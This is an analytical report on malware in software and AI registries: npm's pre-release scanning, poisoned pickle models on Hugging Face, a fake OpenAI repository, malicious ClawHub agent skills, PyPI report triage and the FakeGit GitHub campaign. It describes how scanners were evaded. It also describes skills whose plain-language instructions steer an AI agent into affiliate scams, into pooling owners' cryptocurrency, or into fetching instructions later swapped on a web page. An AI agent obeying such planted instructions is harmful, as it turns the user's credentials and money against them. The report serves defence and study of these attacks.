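On July 28 npm announced that it would scan new packages before anyone could install them. According to GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata*, the wait is typically about five minutes, but can be 15 or more at busy times or for large packages. npm then releases the package, holds it for a person to review, or blocks it. The publisher of a blocked package "may receive a notification" with the option to appeal, and npm may act against the account. A maintainer who notices a mistake during the wait can't withdraw the version until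 the scan is over.

The announcement also introduced rules for dual-use code, meaning legitimate security tools or research code that resemble malware. Maintainers must declare such code in the package's settings and include a text file that explains what it does and why. npm's reviewers read this file, but a declaration doesn't guarantee publication and may lead to extra scanning. Maintainers must also publish through a method that enforces two-factor authentication and keep the declaration in every later version. npm is phasing the rules in, and it emails maintainers who need to make a declaration so that it doesn't block them by default.

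OpenSourceMalware welcomed the hold as the right design but argued that npm had changed little else. It reasoned from GitHub's April statement that if npm was already scanning every version, it has moved the same engine to an earlier point, and that engine had let through thousands of malicious packages. This is a reasonable inference, but GitHub named no engine in either announcement. GitHub also published no catch rate, false-positive rate or time limit for appeals, so outsiders cannot tell whether the new system is better than the old one.

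Running the same scanner during the hold, before release, would still help, because people can install a malicious package before npm catches it after release. If PyPI had caught the Anthropic model's package before release instead of an hour after, the package would not have reached the 15 systems that ran it.

OpenSourceMalware also argues that a decision within five minutes contradicts the human review GitHub described in April. Either people are reviewing hundreds of detections a day almost instantly, or npm has automated the blocking it had called too risky. The contradiction is weaker than it looks because five minutes is the typical wait for a release, and most releases are harmless. A suspicious package can go to manual review, for which GitHub gives no time limit. But the announcement lists blocking as a separate outcome, so npm probably blocks some packages without a person reviewing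 them first.

Research suggests that five minutes is long enough for more than signatures and simple rules, contrary to the third objection. Packj's sandbox took 18 seconds per package and PyGuard took 34. At PyGuard's cost of about 2.3 cents per package, npm could scan its whole daily intake with a similar system for about $700. Even CHASE would usually finish within five minutes. But malware will look harmless in a scan that short if it sleeps for an hour, or acts only in a certain country or on a certain company's machines. A package that adds a malware loader in its third version will also look harmless until that version arrives.

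A more obvious weakness of the dual-use rules is that no attacker will volunteer a declaration, so the paperwork falls on security researchers and toolmakers. OpenSourceMalware, which publishes such tools itself, also complains that the label is permanent, even if a maintainer later removes the risky function. GitHub doesn't say whether the label applies to the harmless test packages that researchers often publish under a company's internal package names to look for dependency confusion. This matters because 13 of the 92 packages that Montaruli and colleagues' detector caught on PyPI were proofs of concept, some of which sent basic information about the user's machine to an outside address. The declaration is best seen as a way to reduce false alarms, since it gives reviewers some context for packages that a scanner would otherwise flag with every release.

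The hold will also change what attackers do. Guo and colleagues found that 80% of the malicious npm packages in their collection used no evasion technique, which they attribute to the lack of compulsory scanning before release. An attacker can now learn within minutes whether a package has passed and, if it hasn't, submit another variant. npm can make this harder by acting against the accounts behind blocked packages, but throwaway accounts, like new variants, are easy to create.

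### The flood of August 2026

The flood of malicious npm packages that Sonatype calls Flooding Dropper came a week after the announcement. *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* (Loupia, 2026) dates the flood to August 4–6. The Hacker News (2026) calls the packages' loader WEL1DROPPER. Published totals differ, partly because some count packages and others count releases. Socket's *Flooding Dropper* (2026) lists 865 releases of 789 packages.

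It's unclear whether the new scan was running, because GitHub gave no start date. It wrote that npm "will" scan new packages, but also that the waiting times "reflect current typical behavior", which suggests that npm was already holding at least some releases in July. If the scan covered these packages, nearly 800 of them got past it. Otherwise, the flood tested only the older system.

Either way, npm let people install the packages, and the attacker was able to keep publishing for two days. npm therefore took at least two days to shut out the whole campaign, but these dates don't show how long each package was available.

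If the scan was running, it failed badly, because the malware was not subtle. Socket describes a loader that picks a payload for the victim's operating system, downloads it, writes it to a temporary folder and starts it as a hidden process. Static rules can look for that sequence. The attacker did make detection somewhat harder, since the packages differed slightly from one another, which defeats exact fingerprints. OpenSourceMalware found no install script, while Socket found that the code could run at installation or on import. A scanner that concentrates on install scripts would have had less to examine.

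The ChainDrop worm, a copy of Shai-Hulud, appeared in the same days. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026) dates its discovery to August 4. In July, OpenSourceMalware had predicted that npm's scan would at least stop exact reuse of Shai-Hulud code, but ChainDrop still spread. Its code may have changed enough to pass the scan, or npm may not have turned the scan on yet. GitHub could help settle which by publishing the scan's start date.

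### Malware that waits to be used

Some malware does nothing until a program uses the package for its advertised purpose. The npm package indexed-btree, for example, imitated sorted-btree, a legitimate library that keeps data in order. A user uploaded it on June 18, 2026, before the announcement of the new scan, and it was downloaded millions of times, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026). By the report's publication on September 22, npm had removed it and ten related packages.

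The attacker hid the loader inside the function that stores a value, which most users of such a library would call first. Installing the package did not run the loader, and there was no install script for npm 12 to block. Once a program stored a value, the loader collected details about the machine and fetched the next stage in encrypted pieces from a public blockchain. It then deleted the malicious files and removed the trigger from the package's own code, so that a later inspection of the victim's copy might find nothing. The campaign may have earned its operators 109 units of the cryptocurrency ether, worth about €231,000.

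The security company Checkmarx, which analysed the package, sees it as part of a shift away from install scripts in response to npm 12. This isn't certain, because the upload came before npm 12's release in July, although npm had already announced the change.

A sandbox that only installs and imports packages would have missed indexed-btree. One that also calls each function with sample data might have triggered the loader, but large libraries have thousands of functions, and some malware acts only on particular inputs. Reading the code is more likely to work here, because a function that stores a value has no reason to start a separate, disguised script. A static rule or a language model could flag that mismatch if the scanner checks the whole library, not only the files that run first.

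npm's hold applies to new releases, so it would not by itself have caught a package that was already in the registry. npm can close that gap by scanning old packages again whenever it improves its detection. Until it does, the packages that its earlier scanner missed stay available until somebody reports them.

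## Checking AI models and agent skills

Package scanners look for suspicious code. Model hubs and skill registries also need other checks, because the dangerous part of an upload may not look like code. In a model, it can be in the instructions for loading the file. An agent skill may be a page of plain English that an AI agent follows using its owner's passwords and permissions.

### Model files that run code

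Python programmers often save models with pickle, a tool that turns an object in memory into a file and back again. It is the default format in PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python follows to rebuild the object. These instructions can import a function from a Python library and run it.

Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that a pickle file can't contain a new function, but it can import a built-in one that runs any text as code and pass it a malicious program. Loading the model is enough to run that program. In Hugging Face's demonstration, the injected code runs first and the data then loads as usual, so a user might notice nothing. Rapid7, a security company, found pickle model files on Hugging Face that installed remote access trojans, programs that let an outsider control the machine.

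Hugging Face's Safetensors format avoids the problem because it stores only the model's numbers and their layout. The machine-learning library Keras, however, allows model layers that contain code. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) lists ways to run code through three more formats, so a platform that banned only pickle would still accept other models that can run code.

### What Hugging Face scans and what users see

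Hugging Face scans every file in a repository each time somebody saves a change. It uses ClamAV, a free antivirus program, and Picklescan, which it built with Microsoft. Picklescan lists the functions a pickle file would import, without running the file, and Hugging Face shows the list to visitors with suspicious entries highlighted. ClamAV originally could not recognise pickle attacks, but Cisco has since extended it to detect malicious code in common model formats.

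Outside companies also scan the files, including Protect AI, which joined in October 2024, and JFrog, a software company. VirusTotal (2025) announced in October 2025 that its results would appear on the site too.

Hugging Face's scanning partners disagree about what to flag. Protect AI treats any model file that can run code as suspicious, whatever the code does. By April 2025 it had scanned 4.47 million model versions and reported 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models, a figure that includes harmless code. According to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*, JFrog's scanner analyses the code to judge whether it is harmful, because code in a model file is not always malicious. Protect AI's rule is harder to evade, but its warnings are less informative.

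A visitor sees an "ok" or "infected" badge beside each file, and a warning on the whole repository if any file is unsafe. If VirusTotal flags a file, the site links to the public report. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* explains that a file without a badge may be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed. The file is already on the site during the scan, which can take a few minutes.

These are warnings, whereas npm holds a package until it has been scanned. Hugging Face advises the repository's owner to remove a suspicious file, but this doesn't help if the owner is the attacker.

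### How the nullifAI models escaped

In January 2025 ReversingLabs found two models on Hugging Face that gave an attacker remote control of any computer that ran them. The company called the technique nullifAI. heise online's *Hugging Face* reports that the site's scans by Protect AI and ClamAV had found no problem, and that Picklescan had apparently not recognised the file as a pickle.

The attacker had compressed the models in a format that PyTorch doesn't normally use, which is probably why Picklescan missed them. The format also prevented PyTorch's standard loading function from opening them, and ReversingLabs thought they looked more like a test of the method than a working attack.

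The second trick, which mattered more, was to damage the pickle data just after the malicious instructions. Picklescan checked that a file was valid before it looked for dangerous functions, so it stopped at the damage. Python follows the instructions in order without checking the file first, so it had already run the malicious code by the time it reached the damage. ReversingLabs confirmed this with two harmless test files that differed by a single byte. Picklescan warned about the intact file but only reported an error on the broken one, though the code in both ran.

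Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours of the report and changed Picklescan to find dangerous functions in broken files. This fixed the flaw, but Picklescan still compares a file's imports with a list of functions known to be dangerous, so an attacker only has to find a dangerous function that is missing from the list. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) reports that the security firm did this that September, when it uploaded a malicious pickle file to a test repository on Hugging Face and no scanner flagged it.

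A scanner could instead allow only functions known to be safe. Hugging Face's documentation raises this idea, but Checkmarx doubts that anyone could keep a safe list flexible enough for all the code that models legitimately use. Its researchers had also found gaps in the existing lists. Hugging Face has chosen to make the pickle format as safe as possible. It told ReversingLabs that its other options were to ban pickle or do nothing.

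### The fake OpenAI repository

On May 7, 2026, the security company HiddenLayer found malware in a Hugging Face repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter. The repository imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter release and copied its description almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's documentation. The main addition was an instruction to download the repository and run a script.

HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a script that printed fake training output to look like an ordinary model loader. The script then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. On Windows, the command eventually installed a program that stole browser passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. On Mac and Linux, it failed silently. Because the command was stored on another site, the attacker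 could change the payload without editing the repository.

The malicious code was in an ordinary Python script, not in the model, so a ban on pickle would have made no difference. Picklescan examines pickle files, so it would not have checked the script. HiddenLayer doesn't report what the other scanners found, but if any of them flagged the script, the warning did not keep the repository off the front page. The static rules that package scanners use could have flagged several things in the script, since a model loader has no reason to decode a hidden web address, switch off certificate checks and start a hidden command window.

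The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. HiddenLayer thinks these numbers were almost certainly inflated. Of the accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names in one of two machine-made patterns, such as a first and last name followed by three digits. The download count is therefore a poor guide to how many people ran the script, and nobody has published a count of victims.

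The repository was probably up for less than a day. HiddenLayer says that the downloads and likes accumulated in under 18 hours, and Hugging Face had removed the repository by May 8. But HiddenLayer gives neither an upload time nor a removal time, so the repository may have been online unnoticed before the downloads and likes began to rise. The campaign had begun by April 24, 13 days before the discovery, when another account uploaded six repositories with a nearly identical script that fetched its command from the same address.

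The ranking failed separately from the scan, and with more serious effects. A fake repository poses little danger if nobody visits it, but the top of a trending list puts it in front of people who would never have searched for it. Hugging Face effectively advertised this one because of likes from accounts that a simple check of usernames would have exposed.

### Android malware in a data set

Attackers can also use a model hub just to store malware. Bitdefender's *Android Trojan Campaign Uses Hugging Face Hosting for RAT Payload Delivery* describes a fake security app called TrustBastion, which asked users to install an update as soon as they opened it. The update, downloaded from a Hugging Face dataset, was spyware that recorded the screen and imitated the login pages of payment services.

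The attackers uploaded a new, slightly different build roughly every 15 minutes so that no file matched the fingerprint of an earlier one. After about 29 days the data set had more than 6,000 saved changes, or about one every seven minutes, so some builds must have involved more than one change. Bitdefender does not suggest that AI wrote the builds.

The data set stayed up for more than a month before it disappeared at the end of December 2025. Another repository soon appeared with the same code under a different app name. Hugging Face removed the malware quickly once Bitdefender reported it.

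Hugging Face already showed VirusTotal's results by then, but OpenClaw, the project behind the agent of that name, says that the integration only looks up a file's fingerprint in VirusTotal's database. If so, it could not recognise a file that was 15 minutes old. Two cruder checks, for installable Android apps and for very frequent updates, would have worked better, because few data sets need such apps and hardly any need 200 updates a day for a month. Security researchers sometimes share collections of apps, so holding such uploads for review would be fairer than banning them.

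### ClawHub's first months

ClawHub, the catalogue of skills for the OpenClaw agent, lets anyone with an account publish. In an audit of all 2,857 skills then in the catalogue, the security company Koi judged 341 malicious and traced 335 of those to a single campaign (*ClawHavoc 341 Malicious ClawedBot Skills Found by the Bot They Were Targeting*, 2026).

Most of these skills offered something ordinary, such as tracking a cryptocurrency wallet or summarising YouTube videos. Their instructions listed a "prerequisite" to install, which was a password stealer. Some of the downloads were password-protected archives, which a scanner can't open.

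By February 16 Koi had counted 824 malicious skills in a catalogue of more than 10,700. OpenSourceMalware had found over 700 by the end of March, about a fifth of them aimed at people in marketing and social media, who hold valuable logins but get less attention from security teams than programmers do. A 2026 paper, *ClawdPwned*, found 49 likely malicious skills out of 2,556, or 2%, compared with 12% in Koi's first audit. The teams may have copied the catalogue at different times or used different criteria for what counts as malicious, and near-copies from one campaign make up almost all of Koi's total.

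Some harmful skills contain no malware. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found one that posed as a financial adviser and directed the agent to recommend products through the publisher's affiliate links. Another had agents pool their owners' cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet. The operator bought a new token at the lowest price before giving the agents any, and could later sell at a profit to outsiders who mistook the agents' activity for real demand. Antivirus programs don't detect these skills because the harm comes from the instructions the agent follows.

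### The checks ClawHub added

In February 2026 OpenClaw began sending every skill to VirusTotal, where a language model summarised what the skill actually did. ClawHub approved skills with a benign verdict, put a warning on suspicious ones and blocked malicious ones. It repeated the scan daily. The scan ran after publication, and OpenClaw admitted that harmful instructions in plain language would not trigger a virus signature.

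ClawHub then added ClawScan, an AI agent that reviews each skill. In June it added SkillSpector, a scanner from the chip company NVIDIA that looks for hidden instructions and for mismatches between a skill's stated purpose and its behaviour. Releases now stay out of search and downloads until the checks pass, according to OpenClaw's *Publishing*. If the checks keep failing or run out of time, ClawHub doesn't publish the release. OpenClaw had earlier written only that new releases "may" stay out of the catalogue until review finished.

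OpenClaw published results for 67,453 skills, of which ClawScan classified 206 as malicious and 25,504 as suspicious. ClawScan's evidence comes from SkillSpector, VirusTotal and ClawHub's own static rules, and these three scanners rarely agreed. SkillSpector flagged nearly half of all skills, VirusTotal flagged under 8%, and only 468 skills were flagged by all three. Of the 206 malicious skills, VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector only 14. OpenClaw takes this as evidence that the scanners look for different risks and that an AI judge has to weigh their findings.

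That is plausible, but we can't tell from the figures how accurate the judge is. ClawScan receives VirusTotal's result before it decides, so their verdicts aren't independent, and nobody has reported an independent check of the 206. The 25,504 suspicious verdicts are a more practical problem, because users who see warnings on 38% of the catalogue will soon learn to ignore them.

Unit 42 found five harmful skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May. One repeated the fake-prerequisite trick almost exactly and still received a "Pass". In another, the attacker padded a file to 22 megabytes so scanners with a size limit would not read it. JFrog exposed that skill in March, but users could still download it in mid-May. These results predate the June changes, so they don't measure the current system.

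ClawHub has since begun to refuse some files that its scanners can't read. For example, it rejects skills with compiled Python files because a scanner it added from the Chinese company Tencent can't inspect them, according to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*. Model hubs should do the same by default. The nullifAI models, the password-protected archives and the padded file all relied on scanners being unable to read something, so holding unreadable files for review would make those tricks less useful.

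A publisher whose skill ClawHub blocks can download the scan results, fix the skill and submit a new version, according to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*. Honest publishers need these results, but attackers can also use them to work out what to change in theirs.

A skill can also turn harmful after it passes a check. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported in August on attackers who cloned existing skills and added malicious code later. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads. Scanning every new version is a defence against that, but not against the method in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026). In a June experiment it describes, a security firm published a harmless skill that told the agent to fetch further instructions from a web page. After the skill passed every check, the firm replaced the page. Rescanning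 would not have helped, because the skill itself never changed.

### Which check suits which upload

| Upload | How it does harm | Most useful check | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle model | Runs code on loading | Refuse the format, or load it in a sandbox first | Code that waits, or alters the model |
| Safetensors model | Can't run code by itself | Check that the file is valid, then scan any scripts beside it | A model trained to misbehave |
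| Script in a model repository | The user runs it | Static rules, as for packages | A well-disguised loader |
| Data set | Stores a payload for another program | Review of unusual file types and upload rates | A payload disguised as data |
| Agent skill | The agent follows its instructions | Comparison of the stated purpose with the contents | Linked pages that change later |

Banning pickle would be the most reliable measure for models because it does not depend on recognising an attack, but it would break many existing projects. A hub could ban it in new uploads first and keep old files available behind a warning, which would spare most users the disruption while the format falls out of use.

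A hub could load each remaining pickle file in a sandbox. This would have caught the nullifAI code regardless of the damage to the file, if the test machine could open the file's unusual compression format. Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* (2024) notes that isolation also limits the damage on a user's own computer, but describes an attack called Sleepy Pickle that gets around this by changing the model instead of the machine. A sandbox that checks for stolen files or strange connections would detect little.

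Publisher verification helps against impostors. *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026) describes people claiming owner names on ClawHub that suggest somebody else's organisation. ClawHub now rejects a plugin, a larger kind of add-on, if the owner name in its title doesn't match the account that publishes it, and it reserves labels such as "official" and "verified". The matching rule protects a name only once its rightful owner holds it. It would not have stopped Open-OSS, which used a plausible name and a copied description to impersonate OpenAI without needing its account.

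A hub can't have a person read every upload, but its trending list is short enough that someone could check each new entry before it appears. The hub could also exclude likes from newly created accounts when it calculates the ranking. Attackers would respond by ageing their fake accounts, which takes time. Even then, a reviewer could still see a copied description beside a script that nobody at OpenAI wrote.

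## Handling abuse reports and finding the rest of a campaign

When somebody reports malware that the scanners missed, the platform has to judge the report quickly and should also look for the attacker's other uploads. PyPI has a carefully considered system for judging reports and has described much of it publicly. GitHub's handling of one very large campaign in 2026 shows how much malware a platform can leave up when it removes only the items on somebody's list.

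### From an inbox to a button

For years PyPI took malware reports by email. PyPI's *Inbound Malware Volume Report* (2023) explains that the emails had no set format, so staff couldn't easily tell which ones concerned the same package, and they had to answer the duplicates too. PyPI removed more than 12,000 projects for malware, spam and similar abuse in 2022, up from 65 in 2019.

In 2024 PyPI added a "Report project as malware" button to its project pages. Only logged-in users can see it, which lets PyPI track who reports what and makes abuse harder. According to PyPI's *Malware Reporting Evolved*, the reporter must give a reason and a link to the file or lines of code that show the problem. The link saves the most time because it takes the reviewer straight to the evidence. Socket, summarising figures PyPI gave in 2024, reports that staff spent less than a minute on more than 95% of the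 cases they resolved within a day.

Researchers who scan PyPI with their own software can apply to submit reports through an API instead. PyPI vets these trusted reporters, whom it calls Observers, and gives their reports extra weight.

According to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, Mike Fiedler is PyPI's only full-time safety engineer, and he sorts abuse reports with a few volunteers and outside reporters. Larson (2026), in *PSF Security Engineer Update (PyCon US 2026)*, counted more than 2,800 malware reports since the previous year's conference, or about eight a day.

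### Quarantine without a person

A report that arrives overnight may wait hours for a reviewer. PyPI can quarantine a project, which stops people from installing it while staff decide what to do. In December 2024, PyPI's *Project Quarantine* proposed doing this automatically after reports from two trusted reporters, or from one trusted reporter and one ordinary user. At most one ordinary user's report would count, so throwaway accounts could not trigger a quarantine on their own.

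The same limit applies to honest users. When attackers put malware in the popular package LiteLLM in March 2026, PyPI received 13 reports through its report button. Under the proposed rule, those 13 would have counted as one, and the package would have stayed up until a trusted reporter or a staff member acted.

In January 2026 Fiedler added a feature that lets a report from one highly trusted researcher trigger a quarantine, to stop newly published malware sooner, according to the Python Software Foundation's *PSF Meeting Minutes for Feb. 11, 2026*. This is the closest thing to a public statement of the current rule. The 2024 triggers were only one idea, and it isn't clear that PyPI adopted them unchanged. PyPI promised a fuller description of the system in April, but the latest entries on its blog at the start of December did not include one.

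The monthly figures suggest that the single-report route accounts for many of the automatic quarantines. In December 2025, before that route existed, automatic quarantine caught just over 50 projects when there were more than 300 reports, according to the Python Software Foundation's *PSF Meeting Minutes for Jan. 14, 2026*. It caught 52 in January, 131 of 233 reported packages in February (*PSF Meeting Minutes for March 11, 2026*), and more than 58% of 247 packages, or about 144, in March (*PSF Meeting Minutes for April 8, 2026*).

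Only 85 of the March reports had the backing of several independent researchers. Even if each of those 85 concerned a different package, about 59 packages went into quarantine without a second researcher's confirmation. Ordinary users may have supplied the second report for some of these packages, but the February jump came right after the new feature.

### Wrong, malicious and duplicate reports

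The Foundation reported no false positives from automatic quarantine between December and February. That covers roughly 233 quarantines, which is a good record but a short one. Even if each quarantine had an independent 1.3% chance of being wrong, there would be about a one in twenty chance of no mistakes in 233. At March's volume, a 1.3% error rate would mean about two wrongly frozen projects a month.

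Most of the targets are also easy to judge, because they are new packages that exist only to do harm. Staff who quarantined by hand did about as well. They froze around 140 projects in the last months of 2024 and released one, whose owner had broken the rules by disguising his code and then fixed it. Some quarantines count as correct even though nobody was under attack, because researchers and teachers sometimes upload malware to the registry as an exercise. PyPI's board wants to tell them to stop.

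Somebody might dishonestly report a rival's project, or steal a trusted reporter's login and use it to freeze projects. The single-report route makes stealing a login more rewarding, because one account is now enough. Applying that route only to new packages limits the damage, because few people depend on them, whereas wrongly freezing a popular library would break many software builds. In March, PyPI's software automatically quarantined telnyx, an established package, but only about two hours after the first report. Evidently that report was not enough, either because an ordinary user sent it or because established packages need more.

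PyPI also checks the reporters. In January Fiedler built a dashboard that shows how effective each one is, which should let PyPI withdraw trust from someone whose reports are repeatedly wrong. The board has said it wants partners who will help improve the quality of outside scans, so some of those scans presumably need improvement.

Duplicate reports used to be a nuisance, but they now help confirm that a package is malicious. PyPI received 298 reports about 247 packages in March, so about one in six repeated an earlier report. A second report adds evidence only if the reporters investigated independently. Two companies that run the same scanner or copy each other's findings will make the same mistakes.

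### Reports written with AI

AI makes it easy to write a report that looks careful. According to the Foundation's minutes from early 2026, a working group discussed how security teams should organise themselves now that generative AI has increased their load, "whether reports are valid or not". The group was talking about vulnerabilities, which are accidental flaws, but teams that handle malware reports face the same pressure. PyPI had a mild version of this problem in February, when a researcher using AI sent five patches for rare faults in its code. None fixed an active vulnerability, and each needed extra work before PyPI could use it.

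During the LiteLLM attack, an engineer at the company FutureSearch asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, why a laptop had frozen under thousands of unexplained processes. FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* reproduces the conversation. Claude at first ruled out malware and blamed runaway processes of its own. It found the malicious file inside LiteLLM only after the engineer kept pressing. The engineer then had Claude download a fresh copy from PyPI into an isolated environment to check that the file came from there. The engineer, who had no training in security research, emailed PyPI about 45 minutes after the investigation began.

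If the engineer had accepted the first answer, PyPI would not have received this report. In another case, an AI tool might just as confidently flag a harmless package as malicious. A platform can't reliably tell which reports a model wrote, but it doesn't need to, because it can ask for evidence that a reviewer can check in a minute, such as the exact lines of code. PyPI's button already does this.

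### Searching for everything similar

Once a platform has confirmed one malicious upload, the easiest next step is to look at the account that uploaded it. Since August 2025, PyPI's staff have had a button that quarantines everything a user owns, according to the Python Software Foundation's *PSF Meeting Minutes for Sept. 10, 2025*. In March 2026 Fiedler added a page that lists all of a user's files. PyPI also began publishing machine-readable ownership data, which helps outside researchers connect packages from the same campaign.

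Searching by account works when an attacker publishes everything from one account. But in March Fiedler dealt with a campaign that used several accounts, some of them hijacked, and hid its malware's trigger in a chain of packages that depended on one another. Quarantining everything a hijacked account owns would also freeze the victim's legitimate projects.

Other clues can link uploads from different accounts. Attackers reuse description templates and pack their files in the same way, and their programs often connect to the same server, as the programs in the fake OpenAI repository and its six predecessors did. Timing is another clue, since a program that manages hundreds of uploads tends to update them on a schedule.

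### Ten thousand repositories

A developer found the biggest GitHub case of 2026 by accident, while checking whether their own project appeared in search engines. Bing returned somebody else's repository with the same name, description and complete change history. Someone had edited its README an hour earlier to add a link to a zip archive. *I discovered a large-scale malware distribution campaign on GitHub* describes how the developer soon came across a second copied project with the same kind of link. The archive contained a Trojan, a malicious program that poses as a harmless one.

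The developer asked GitHub to delete both repositories and heard nothing for two weeks. About a month after that, GitHub wrote that it had removed them.

The developer then wanted to know how many more such repositories there were. GitHub has about 500 million repositories and allows an ordinary user 5,000 automated requests an hour, so even one request for each would take more than 11 years. The developer narrowed the search by timing, because both known repositories kept deleting their latest change and making it again every few hours. A public archive that records all such activity held 16 million changes from the previous five days, but only about 3,000 repositories had changed that often. Further filters left 14.

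The developer had begun to write this up as a minor nuisance when a final check by hand showed that all 14 had last changed 20 hours earlier, so "every few hours" was wrong. When the developer loosened the limit to between one and 24 changes a day, the script found 40,000 candidates, of which 10,000 fitted the rest of the pattern.

The lesson for a platform is uncomfortable. Its staff could run a sensible search, find 14 repositories, delete them and close the case.

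The developer writes that all 10,000 contained a Trojan, but describes a script that matched a pattern and doesn't mention opening every archive, so a few may have been harmless. GitHub evidently found the list convincing, because it deleted all of them. The developer says this happened within hours of publication.

A few hours after publication, the developer ran the script again and added the newly found repositories to the article. They were still up a month later, according to the follow-up, *What does GitHub's security team even do?*. The search box on GitHub's website also returned similar repositories, though the results varied between attempts and included legitimate projects.

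GitHub had earlier warnings. Someone had described the scheme on Reddit in February 2025. *The rise of malicious repositories on GitHub* (2026), last updated in mid-March, describes a fake repository that was still up about ten days after the writer had reported it with a VirusTotal result attached. The writer also found more than 100 others with a simple search, some with descriptions that a language model had apparently written.

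### FakeGit

In July the browser-security company Island published its own count in *AgentBaiting* (2026), attributing about 7,600 malicious repositories from about 6,600 GitHub profiles to an operation called FakeGit. More than 800 posed as agent skills or as MCP servers, programs that connect an AI agent to an outside service such as Gmail. Island and the developer both describe an archive containing a small launcher, an interpreter for the Lua language, and a Lua program disguised as another kind of file. Island identifies the malware as SmartLoader, which then installs a password stealer called StealC. The developer links to earlier articles that describe the same two programs and the same operation.

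So the two counts very probably describe one campaign, or at least one group's methods, but neither Island nor the developer reports how many repositories appear in both. The combined total could be anywhere from 10,000, if all of Island's 7,600 were among the developer's 10,000, to about 17,600, if none were. A fresh search by Island would have missed any repositories GitHub had already deleted. Both published their lists, so anyone could find the overlap by comparing them.

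Techzine's *Fake GitHub projects lure AI agents into malware* explains that Island's figure of 14 million downloads counts requests for 335 files in 211 repositories, including repeated requests and those from scanners and other automated traffic. That averages about 66,000 requests per repository, which is a lot for obscure copies of other people's projects, so most of the requests probably didn't come from human victims. The figure may also leave out some victims, because thousands of the fake repositories kept the archive in a place where GitHub publishes no download count.

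### AI assistants that pass on the link

Island also checked whether AI assistants would find the fakes by themselves. It asked Claude Code for a free skill for writing cinematic prompts and instructions for installing it. In one run, Claude recommended a harmless repository but offered a malicious one as an alternative and repeated that repository's instructions, which told the user to click past any security warning. In other runs, it detected the suspicious contents and refused to recommend the repository. When Island asked for a free MCP server for the retailer Walmart, Gemini put a malicious repository first, and ChatGPT recommended the same one as the best of three options to start with.

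These tests show that it can happen, but not how often. Island gives no success rate, and it asked for narrow, free tools, which may have few legitimate alternatives. The Hacker News (2026) describes an agent doing what the attacker wants without any human involvement, which goes further than the tests did. In all but one test, the assistants only gave a person links or instructions. In the exception, Claude Code downloaded the files but stopped before running them, according to Techzine.

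Even so, the tests give platforms more reason to remove fake repositories quickly. A fake repository that nobody visited used to be nearly harmless, so it made sense to leave it until last. But popularity has little effect on an assistant's choice when a project's name fits the request. The Walmart repository had only five stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes.

Island found more than 600 entries for the campaign's repositories in public catalogues of skills and MCP servers. Some reproduced the attacker's instructions, including the download link, giving people and agents another way to reach the malware. Island couldn't tell whether the catalogues had collected the entries automatically or somebody had submitted them. Where the link leads back to GitHub, deleting the malware there breaks every copy of the link.

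### Why GitHub may have stopped

GitHub does not appear to have publicly explained why it deleted the listed repositories but left the later ones up. The developer blames indifference or bureaucracy. Fairer explanations exist, but they don't account for everything.

One possible explanation is procedural. The developer had decided not to send GitHub a second request, and added the new finds to the article instead of the list GitHub had worked through. Someone at GitHub may have treated that list as a single job and finished it. That would explain the month without blaming anybody, but it would also mean that nobody at GitHub had the job of looking for the rest.

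Legitimate projects that resemble malicious ones are a more serious obstacle. Copying a public project is usually allowed, and many honest developers offer zip archives and update their READMEs often. Of the developer's 40,000 candidates, only 10,000 fit the full pattern. Across 500 million repositories, a rule that wrongly matched one in 10,000 would flag 50,000 innocent projects, five times as many as the developer found.

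Each clue on its own is weak for a different reason:

| Clue | What it finds in this campaign | Who else it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Same account | Very little, as most profiles had one repository | Owners of hijacked accounts |
| Shared README template | Thousands of repositories | Honest projects with the same headings |
| Timing of changes | 40,000 candidates, a quarter of them matching | Busy projects and automated updates |
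| Contents of the archive | The launcher, the Lua program and its disguise | Few honest projects |

The archive is the best evidence, and GitHub can read it without the limits outsiders face. It could use timing and templates to choose which repositories to examine, then judge each one by its archive. At a minute per archive, one person would need about four working weeks to check 10,000, so software would have to do most of the checking. An antivirus scan is a reasonable start, since VirusTotal recognised the Trojan when the developer submitted the archive, though not when they submitted only the link.

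GitHub has reason to be careful about whom it punishes. Some of the accounts behind the fake repositories were old, which suggests that attackers had hijacked them. The copied commit histories also list real developers as contributors, so a search that followed contributors would lead to the developers whose work was copied. But GitHub can remove a repository without closing the owner's account, so doubts about the owner are no reason to leave the malicious archive up.

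GitHub may also have had more urgent work. In the same months it was dealing with worms in npm packages that millions of programs use, and a fake copy of an unknown project looks minor beside those. It may also catch far more than the developer or Island could measure, because a repository that GitHub removes early never appears in anybody's count. Still, repositories that a public script had already identified needed little further investigation, and GitHub had acted on that script's results once before.

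GitHub could best handle the risk of mass error by making removals reversible, as PyPI does. It could hide a matching repository, tell the owner why, restore it on appeal, and permanently delete only archives it has confirmed as malicious. It could also repeat the search daily for some weeks after a large removal. The developer's second run found new repositories within hours of the first list's publication, so even a thorough single search would have been out of date by that evening.

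## Quarantine, removal and clean-up

Platforms usually delete malware when they find it, but a milder step may be better while staff are still unsure whether an upload is malicious. Deletion may also achieve little if the attacker can upload the same malware again.

### What a platform can do

| Action | What users can still get | Can the platform undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Show a warning | Everything | Yes |
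| Hide from search | Everything, with a link or the exact name | Yes |
| Withdraw a release | Other releases, and on PyPI the withdrawn one if they ask for that exact version | Yes |
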